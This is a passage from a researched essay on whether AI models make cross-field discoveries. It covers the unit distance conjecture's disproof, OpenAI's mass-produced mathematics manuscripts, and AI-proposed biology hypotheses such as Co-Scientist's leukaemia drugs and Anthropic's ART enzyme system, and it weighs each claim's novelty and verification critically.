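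Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point far from the edge now has 12 points one unit away instead of 4. With a spacing of 1/65 it has 36, and with a spacing of 1/1105 it has 108. But finer grids need far more points. A grid with a spacing of 1/1105 has over a million points even if it is only one unit wide.

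With the best choice of spacing, Erdős's method gives at least this many pairs, for some constant C:

n^(1 + C / log log n)

Log log n grows with n, though extremely slowly, so the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the largest possible number of pairs would eventually fall below n raised to that power.

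On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. According to OpenAI, this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or directed at this problem. The company had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large n for which some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs.

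Nine outside mathematicians gave a simplified proof and commented on the result in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Noga Alon writes that probably every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

### From a grid to a shadow of a grid

Flattening a grid with more dimensions can give more pairs of points exactly one unit apart than an ordinary flat grid with the same number of points. A cube, for example, can be drawn flat with every edge one unit long, so its 8 corners and 12 edges give 8 points and 12 such pairs. A ten-dimensional cube flattened in the same way has 1,024 points, each one unit from ten others, which makes 5,120 pairs. An ordinary 32-by-32 grid also has 1,024 points but only 1,984 pairs.

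Cubes aren't enough to disprove the conjecture, because each new dimension doubles the number of points but adds only one partner per point. To reach n^(1 + δ), the number of partners also has to multiply with each new dimension. If each dimension multiplied the number of points by a million and the number of partners by 1.21, then d dimensions would give n = 1,000,000^d points, each with 1.21^d partners, or about n^0.014. The total number of pairs would then grow like n^1.014, which is fast enough to disprove the conjecture.

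The model got these extra partners from algebraic number theory. We can write Erdős's grid points as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These numbers, called the Gaussian integers, belong to a number field, which is a system made by adding new roots, such as i, to the fractions. A field's degree is how many fractions we need to specify one of its numbers. Adding i alone gives a field of degree two, and adding √2 as well raises the degree to four. The larger field's version of the whole numbers forms a four-dimensional grid, but each number in it still marks a point in the plane.

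Factorisation produces steps of length 1. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime, because (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5. Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1. Erdős used this same step, three across and four up, in the shrunken grid.

In a field of higher degree, one prime number, such as 101 in the simplified proof, can split into many such pairs of factors. Each added pair doubles the number of ways to choose one factor from every pair, so f pairs allow 2^f combinations. If we can turn enough of these combinations into steps of length 1, the number of partners multiplies as the degree rises.

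In these larger fields, however, the factors are usually "ideals", which are sets of numbers, and a combination of ideals need not correspond to any single number. Number theorists sort ideals into classes, and the number of classes is called the class number. If 1,000 combinations fall into 10 classes, at least one class must contain 100 or more of them. Comparing combinations in the same class produces actual numbers of length 1, so the argument works if the combinations greatly outnumber the classes.

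Number theorists already knew how to build infinite "towers" of fields of rising degree in which the class number does not grow too fast. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed the method in the 1960s, and later work showed how to make chosen primes split completely in every field of the tower. The simplified proof also uses powers of the factors, which provide enough combinations to outnumber the classes.

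Finally, the proof takes the grid points inside a limited region of the high-dimensional space and marks where each one falls in the plane. No two fall on the same spot, and steps of length 1 keep their length. The fields must be of a type called CM fields, in which a step of length 1 in the plane is also short in every other direction. Otherwise many of these steps would lead out of the region.

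The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. Sawin (2026) improved the argument in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* and raised the exponent to 1.014114. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* puts the gain at about 1% for each doubling of the number of points, since 2^0.014 is about 1.01. The best upper limit, from 1984, grows like n^(4/3), so the exact answer is still unknown.

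The new arrangement wouldn't help anyone draw a better pattern. If C is 0.7, for example, Erdős's grid has an extra exponent of about 0.13 at 10^100 points, roughly nine times Sawin's. The grid's extra exponent wouldn't fall below Sawin's 0.014 until n, the number of points, had more than 10^21 digits. The discovery matters because it overturned what most experts believed about the problem and used tools from another branch of mathematics.

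### Why hadn't people found it?

Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. He thinks that a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions to find the disproof:

1. They spend significant time on the unit distance problem.
2. They seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős often said he believed it.
3. They think it worthwhile to extend the grid to other number fields, and spend a lot of time trying.
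4. They know enough class field theory, the branch of number theory behind the towers, to see that existing results can finish the proof.

If one mathematician in ten met each of the four conditions, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet them all, though the real odds are unknown.

The third condition was especially hard to meet because the obvious approach fails. Will Sawin, who also contributed to the paper, explains that a mathematician would naturally choose one richer field and take ever larger regions of its grid. This gives the same rate Erdős found, whichever field they choose, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and increased the degree of the field.

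Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had come close. At a colleague's suggestion, he had looked for a counterexample using a family of number fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He had considered letting the degree grow, but found this "very scary" because such calculations are hard to follow and often lead nowhere. He suggests that AI systems may be better at exploring difficult ideas like this for longer without being overwhelmed.

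Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Most of it was attempts to build a counterexample, and the model moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics. When it reached the crucial idea, it became much more methodical. This supports the view that nobody had asked the right question before. A model with frozen parameters found the connection by trying to answer one well-chosen question, without needing to consider random pairs of ideas.

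Asking a model doesn't always work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen describes a problem he had partly solved in 2016. He tried it on GPT-5.5 and made little progress. About a month later, in August 2026, OpenAI sent him a solution from one of its models. The problem was the same, so the newer model, the way OpenAI ran it, or both must have made the difference.

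People might also have solved the unit distance problem if someone had asked a group with the right expertise. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the nine authors would have found a counterexample if it had spent as much time looking for one as the authors spent studying the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to bring such a group together, and Wood herself had never heard of the problem. We can't test her claim, and Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always makes the answer look more obvious than it was.

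The result meets most of the criteria for recombination. The ingredients were on record, no one had successfully combined them, and mathematicians verified the proof. We have only OpenAI's word that the model worked without human help. The two fields were also less distant than they may seem. Erdős's original argument already used facts about which numbers are sums of two squares, and mathematicians had used lattices from similar towers of fields to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres.

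### Counterexamples and proofs

The mathematician Timothy Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had found a counterexample. He could imagine a machine finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

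Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Someone without a 10-bit hint could try all 1,024 possibilities, but trying every 40-bit hint would take about a trillion attempts. A machine with wide knowledge that can try many possibilities would therefore do well on problems that need few hints and much worse on those that need many.

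For the unit distance problem, one hint is "look for a counterexample". This hint gives one bit of information if a proof and a counterexample seem equally likely, but more if experts expect a proof. If they gave a counterexample a 5% chance, the hint would give about 4.3 bits. Sawin suggested another useful hint, which is to raise the degree of the field while keeping the prime factors small.

Gowers thinks the full set of hints is fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a closely related problem, the number of different distances among n points, would need many more. That proof used several surprising ideas. He calls this speculation, and he doesn't expect the advantage to last. In May he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people couldn't dismiss as easier than expected.

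Bloom was also less surprised once he learned that the result was a counterexample. The counterexample shows that number theory can contribute more to such problems than experts suspected, but it provides none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

### The same idea from another model

A single success could be luck, so it matters whether another model can find the same connection. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found it with internet access turned off. Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro before OpenAI announced its result, so the model probably hadn't learned the answer in training.

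Stellar Colosseum has many copies of a model propose proof strategies while others look for flaws. It combines the surviving ideas and records useful results and failed approaches for the next round. After 15 rounds of exploration on the unit distance problem, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's proof.

This is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would be. The researchers chose the problem after OpenAI had shown that the conjecture was false, and one successful run doesn't show how often the system would fail. They say the draft used the same main approach and aimed for a similar bound, but they don't report that outside mathematicians checked it.

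The system does help test Gwern's explanation. Lin and colleagues tried Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 theorem-proving tasks taken from research papers. It solved 30% alone and 54% with Stellar Colosseum, according to an automatic grader. The model's parameters stayed the same, so the gain came from more searching, more checking, and a record of earlier attempts. The software around a model can apparently supply some of what Gwern thought models lacked.

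### The claim OpenAI's researchers withdrew

In October 2025, seven months before the unit distance result, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The claim turned out to be wrong, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports.

Bloom corrected him almost at once. "Open" on Bloom's website means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed. The researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

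Finding those papers was still useful, because mathematicians in different areas often use different words for the same thing, which makes old solutions hard to find. The mathematician Terence Tao considered such literature searches one of the most useful things AI could do at the time. But these searches aren't recombination, because someone had already solved the problems.

The episode also shows how easily people can mistake retrieval for discovery. Checking that a proof is correct doesn't show whether it is new, because a copied proof would also pass. Someone has to search the literature, and the people who maintain lists of open problems don't always know what it contains.

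### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger set of results from an unreleased model, with 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports "more than 350" findings, which are presumably these families. In September, OpenAI had claimed to have solved "more than 100" problems, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the company didn't say which.

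Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers of problems.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts published on 6 October |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after three withdrawals |
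| 372 | Families of related results |
| About 234 | Problems OpenAI says the model solved fully |
| About 156 | Main results with a computer-checked proof |

On these figures, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems and a full solution for about 6%. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, or it could be lower if many of the proofs are wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks OpenAI should also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

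Most of the results came from one standard procedure. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi quotes a line from the prompt telling the model to solve the problem even if it was "open". OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland says people should treat that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results.

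The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If there were about ten failed attempts for every success, and each cost the same as a success, each family cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's salary, so the cost of searching no longer seems a good explanation for a lack of discoveries, at least in mathematics, though the cost of checking the results might be.

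### How many are right?

OpenAI published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, which leaves about 58% without one. An OpenAI representative gave a somewhat lower figure, saying that "about 50%" lacked full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

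Even with a Lean proof, people have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. For example, someone trying to prove that every object of a certain kind has some property might mistakenly define the objects so that none exist. The statement is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Leech and colleagues wrote a few days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

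OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Reports differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the error.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that isn't a reliable error rate, because hardly anyone had read the rest. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable, and some to contain serious errors. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his speciality, number theory. Only seven seemed important to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Assessing several hundred manuscripts will therefore take a lot of expert time, even in a subject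 where checking is unusually easy.

### How many join distant fields?

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the October results connect separate areas of mathematics. Researchers could use Uzzi and colleagues' method and look for unusual pairs of journals in the manuscripts' reference lists, but they could miss some connections because models don't always cite the work they draw on. Wood complained that the original unit distance paper failed to cite closely related work, and Scientific American reported that experts had found the same fault in two results from OpenAI's August release. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the October papers he had looked at cited other people's work better.

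The model's working would be more informative than its references, but OpenAI published summaries of that working for only ten families. For now, the evidence consists of individual cases.

Yuen's problem is about how quickly the chance of winning every copy of a game falls as players who share quantum entanglement play more copies at once. Yuen had proved one rate and wanted to prove a much faster one. He writes that the model's proof starts from his paper and then uses techniques that specialists in operator theory and functional analysis probably knew between them. That fits the idea of recombining known techniques well, though Yuen was giving a first impression before he had digested the proof.

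The most celebrated October result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and other people have checked a Lean proof of the result. Leech and colleagues report that the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This is a striking case of joining known ideas, but both methods seem to come from number theory.

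Another manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This result would connect number theory with the theory of computation, but the connection wouldn't be new, because mathematicians had already linked those subjects in 1970 when they proved the same thing for whole numbers. The proof also depends on two other manuscripts from the release, which nobody had confirmed.

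The release suggests that models are no longer limited to finding counterexamples. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples, and most of the others as general proofs. If these proofs are correct, Gowers was right not to expect the limit to last. But a general proof can also stay entirely within one field, so these results are stronger evidence of the model's ability than of its breadth.

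### Would this work outside mathematics?

Number theorists and geometers specialize in different fields, but they share a language and a standard of proof. Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory but had little experience with the unit distance problem, quickly convinced himself that the model's proof was correct. A biologist and a freight planner would have much more to explain to each other and might not agree on what counts as success.

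The 500,500 flagged pairs in the calculation with 50 million pairs would be much easier to check in mathematics than in medicine. If each came with a proof that a computer could check, the computer could reject the worthless ones and leave people with 500 good ideas. Testing each pair as a possible medical treatment would take about 16 million patients, even if every trial were as small as the one in Albany, which had 32. Models could therefore produce far more discoveries in mathematics, even if they are equally good at suggesting connections in both subjects.

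These results also don't show that a system needs to know anything outside mathematics. OpenAI's model was general-purpose, but the unit distance proof doesn't require biology or economics. A system trained only on mathematics might have found it, as long as it knew both number theory and geometry. We would need to compare a general-purpose model with one trained only on mathematics to find out whether the wider training helped.

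The unit distance case gives some support to having both subjects in one system. A geometry program could have passed questions to a number theory program, but it would first have had to identify number fields as possibly relevant and then send questions about fields of rising degree. Sawin's calculation shows that the more natural question would have had a discouraging answer. Because the model covered both subjects, it could keep adjusting the question and the answer together.

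People had also stated the unit distance problem precisely 80 years earlier. Patel was asking for something harder, a system that notices a possible cure when nobody has asked about that disease. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the October questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model posed those problems itself, but OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked.

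## Have AI models found such connections in biology and medicine?

Patel's question was about medicine, where researchers must test each idea in cells, then usually in animals and patients, and most ideas fail along the way. Since early 2025, several AI systems have produced biological ideas that scientists tested in a laboratory, and the developers often call the results discoveries. How strongly each result supports the hope for recombination depends on whether the link crossed fields, whether it had already been published, who tested it, and how large the effect was.

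### How Co-Scientist produces a hypothesis

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a system that Google built on its general model Gemini. A scientist types in a research goal, and several copies of Gemini work on it with different instructions:

1. A generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate among scientists.
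2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis as a journal's referee would, asking whether it is correct and new. This agent needs a search tool, because without one the system tended to produce implausible ideas that only looked new.
3. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates.
4. A ranking agent sets hypotheses against each other in pairs, simulates a debate about their merits, and picks a winner.
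5. An evolution agent rewrites the top hypotheses, for example by merging two of them or borrowing an analogy. The new versions then enter the tournament.
6. A meta-review agent looks for faults that keep recurring and passes them on to the other agents for the next round. At the end, it writes a summary for the scientist.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. In the standard chess version, the expected score of A against B is:

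E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. If a single result can move a rating by at most 32 points, the favourite would gain about 8 points for winning, while the underdog would gain about 24.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system spent longer on each goal. But a high rating means only that Gemini ranked the idea above competing ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers focus on technical soundness and give novelty less attention than expert reviewers do. If Gemini does the same, it could rate a safe idea above a surprising connection.

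Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rank four AI systems' answers to 11 research goals from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Random ranking would give each system an average of about 2.5, so the experts preferred Co-Scientist only slightly.

### Drugs for leukaemia

Gottweis and colleagues first tested Co-Scientist in the laboratory by having it look for new uses for existing drugs. They gave it 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which make 78,200 possible pairs. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, cancer specialists chose five of its 30 best suggestions to test. Three slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish.

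There was already some evidence for all three drugs. One was binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug, which worked on some leukaemia cells at very low concentrations. An earlier trial had found that it did little for patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment or returned afterwards. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. That may be a better idea, but the earlier trial shows that a drug can work well on cells in a dish and still do little for patients.

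Gottweis and colleagues then asked for candidates that nobody had tested against this leukaemia. Experts picked three from the list, and two of them did little. The third, KIRA6, gave these results:

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 that halved growth (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control, not this leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
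| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells, which is promising. But HL-60 needed about five times as much KIRA6 as the control cells, and MOLM-13 about ten times as much, so KIRA6 would probably harm other cells before it stopped those leukaemias. KIRA6 is also a laboratory compound, not an approved medicine, so it lacks the safety record that makes reusing old drugs attractive.

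The link doesn't cross fields in any strong sense, because KIRA6 blocks a protein called IRE1α that researchers had already studied in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist's own review noted this and rated the idea only moderately novel.

The system also proposed seven drug combinations. Combinations are harder for people to search than single drugs because the number of possible combinations grows so fast. Five of the seven worked better than their individual drugs did separately in one type of leukaemia cell, and three did in another, but only two did so in both.

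### Liver scarring and gene transfer

Researchers used Co-Scientist to look for new ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. They wanted epigenetic targets, the chemical controls that switch genes on and off without changing the DNA sequence. Experts selected three of its top suggestions, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already prescribe for a type of cancer.

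Gottweis and colleagues present this as an unexpected connection between cancer and liver disease, and it comes closer to crossing fields than the leukaemia results do. However, the general link had already been in the liver literature for about 25 years. Vorinostat is a histone deacetylase inhibitor, and in 1999 Toshiro Niki and colleagues reported that another drug of this class stopped the scar-forming cells of rat livers from becoming active. The new test on human tissue still has some value.

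The third test concerned pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel in virus-like particles made of a shell and a tail, and the tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter. Biologists wanted to know how the same pieces of DNA had reached so many species. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had found that the DNA makes its own shell but uses tails from many phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

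The Imperial group had not yet published its answer when it gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched that answer. This is a better test than rediscovering Swanson's old links, because the full answer wasn't in any paper the model could have read. Much of it was already published, though. Penadés and colleagues had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages, so the remaining step was to propose that they take them from many kinds of phage. The group's own experiments are good evidence for the answer, but the whole problem belongs to one speciality.

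### An eye drug and a 12-hour researcher

*Robin* (2025) describes a system from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation. Robin reads papers, proposes laboratory experiments for people to run, analyses the results, and proposes further experiments. FutureHouse gave it an open discovery problem, in Swanson's terms, by asking it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

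A layer of cells behind the retina normally swallows worn-out material from the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed using drugs called ROCK inhibitors to help this layer do so. Ripasudil had the strongest effect of the compounds tested on cells of this type. Doctors in Japan already use it to treat glaucoma, another eye disease.

Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration and for several other diseases of the retina. *Robin* claims only to be the first to propose them for the dry form on the basis of their effect on this swallowing process. The link is therefore between related eye diseases. Ripasudil beat the other compounds in a dish, but that doesn't show it would slow anyone's loss of sight. Robin also needed experts to write careful instructions before its data analysis was reliable.

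*Kosmos* (2025) describes a later system from Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. Kosmos receives a data set and a goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes a report. Its developers highlight seven findings, three of which repeated results people had already reached.

The developers also had scientists check 102 statements from its reports, which few other groups have done. The scientists used a different method for each type of statement.

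| Type of statement | How scientists checked it | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the data themselves | 85.5% |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the conclusion fitted the results | 57.9% |

A proposed link between two fields is usually an interpretation, the type of statement Kosmos most often gets wrong. If a conclusion depends on one statement of each of the three types, and errors are independent, all three will be correct about 41% of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579). Only 19 of the statements were interpretations, so the true accuracy for that type could easily be 40% or 75%.

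### The enzyme system credited to Claude

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic reported the first result from its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system*. The company wrote that Claude had made the discovery with only high-level direction from its scientists.

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic asked Claude to look through DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They narrowed the search to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. One copy was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme's gene when it noticed a short sequence that recurred at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature, and wrote a report for the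 scientists. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the original instructions hadn't mentioned repeats.

The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that also contains evenly spaced repeats. Bacteria use the DNA containing these repeats to make short pieces of RNA that guide a cutting protein to its target. Scientists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool, so a similar system could be valuable. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

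ART resembles CRISPR only in part. SMARTmania reports that the gaps between repeats are 120 to 220 DNA letters long in ART and about 30 in CRISPR, and that ART lacks the genes for CRISPR's own proteins. Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into bacteria and confirmed that the bacteria made short RNAs from them. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs. Nobody knows yet what ART does, so nobody can say how large the effect is.

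Earlier studies had already described the system's enzyme, and Anthropic claims only the repeats and a partner protein as new, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

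Days later, the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre objected that he and his colleagues at the University of Copenhagen had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* summarises his account, which first appeared in the New York Times. He found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the short RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic later drew on. The group hadn't published this work, but Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude.

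Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see those conversations. Mestre told CNN, in a report Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he cannot prove Anthropic used his work. He now thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists played a larger part in guiding the search than the company's description suggests.

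Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, also stresses the people involved, noting that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author once worked for Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. An expert decided to search for reverse transcriptases with unfamiliar partners, regardless of who noticed the repeats.

Even on Anthropic's account, the link is within the molecular biology of microbes. In a virus that infects bacteria, Claude recognised a pattern from one bacterial system. Doing that takes patience and a good knowledge of the subject, but not much breadth.

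### Why credit is hard to assign

Gowers's way of measuring difficulty by the number of hints is useful here too. Suppose a biological puzzle has 64 possible explanations. Picking the right one takes six bits of information, since 2^6 = 64. If published papers rule out all but four explanations, they supply four of the six bits. If the wording of the question rules out two more, the model has to supply only one bit. We can't tell from the correct answer alone whether the model supplied one bit or all six.

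In a real case, nobody can list all the explanations, and hints can come from several places. The model may have read a paper in training or found it with a search tool. The scientist asking the question may also reveal more than intended. The Imperial group already knew the answer when they wrote their question for Co-Scientist, so they knew which background facts were relevant. Someone who didn't know the answer might have included irrelevant facts or left out important ones.

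People also contribute after the model has finished. Co-Scientist gave the cancer specialists 30 suggestions, and they chose five to test in the laboratory. If three of the five work, the specialists deserve some of the credit. To find out how much, researchers could also test a random sample of the rejected suggestions, although that would cost more.

Testing the models without the hints would teach us a good deal. For the gene transfer problem, researchers could train a model on text from before 2023, block its access to later papers, and see whether it still proposes the stolen tails. They could also give human specialists the same question and papers. If most of them found the answer within an afternoon, the model's success would show that it reads quickly, but not that it finds links specialists miss. Only the developers could run the first experiment on Claude or Gemini. Outsiders also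 can't check Anthropic's statement about users' conversations.

The ART dispute raises separate questions about Claude's ability and the benefit to science. If Claude found the system without help from Mestre's files, it showed the same ability whether or not a group in Copenhagen had found it first. But if the group had, specialists were not missing this connection, and science gained at most earlier publication. As with fish oil and the doctors in Albany, we can say only that AI may have saved some time.

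### Better tests of narrower claims

A more recent result is much easier to verify. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Claude designed small proteins to attach to particular target proteins, as many medicines do. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) attached to their target. For 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements, at least one design attached.

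This test has a clear measure of success, and independent laboratories made the measurements. But Claude chose and ran existing protein-design programs and did not propose a new link between fields, so the experiment is best seen as a general model using narrow tools. Attaching to a target is also only the first of many things a drug has to do.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) lists a case in which specialised software combined text mining with biological data and identified a protein called TNIK as a drug target. The company Insilico Medicine then developed a drug against TNIK for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres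 less.

This trial result is more meaningful than anything measured in a dish, although the trial was small and mainly tested safety. It also suggests that searching for drug targets may not require a general system, because Insilico built its software for that one job.

### What happens when people carry out AI's ideas

Individual successes don't show how good AI-generated ideas are on average, since developers publicise the best ones. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford studied this with controlled experiments in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, where ideas are much cheaper to test than in medicine.

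Experts in their first study rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them, and judged the AI's ideas more novel than those of human researchers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how the system worked. It retrieved relevant papers, generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament, much as Co-Scientist does.

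In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas from the first study. Each received a random idea within their preferred topics, with 19 ideas coming from humans and 24 from AI. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

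| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their final scores were lower on all of them. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. With only 43 projects, the final differences between the two groups are less certain and could be due to chance.

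Poor execution probably doesn't explain the fall. Researchers could change experimental details but not the main method, and reviewers found that both groups followed the original ideas about equally well. People working on AI ideas spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, but reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality.

A likelier reason is that readers have to guess whether a proposal will work but can see the results in a finished paper. In most cases, ratings of the proposals correlated only weakly with ratings of the finished papers, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to score lower for excitement once people had tried them. Ratings this unreliable would be nearly useless for finding the 500 good pairs among 50 million.

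The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the size of the fall may be out of date. The ideas also had to fit into three months of computer work, which favours modest proposals. But Co-Scientist also ranks its hypotheses before anyone has tested them, and testing them can take years of laboratory work and clinical trials.

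## How far do experiments and physical limits cap the gains?

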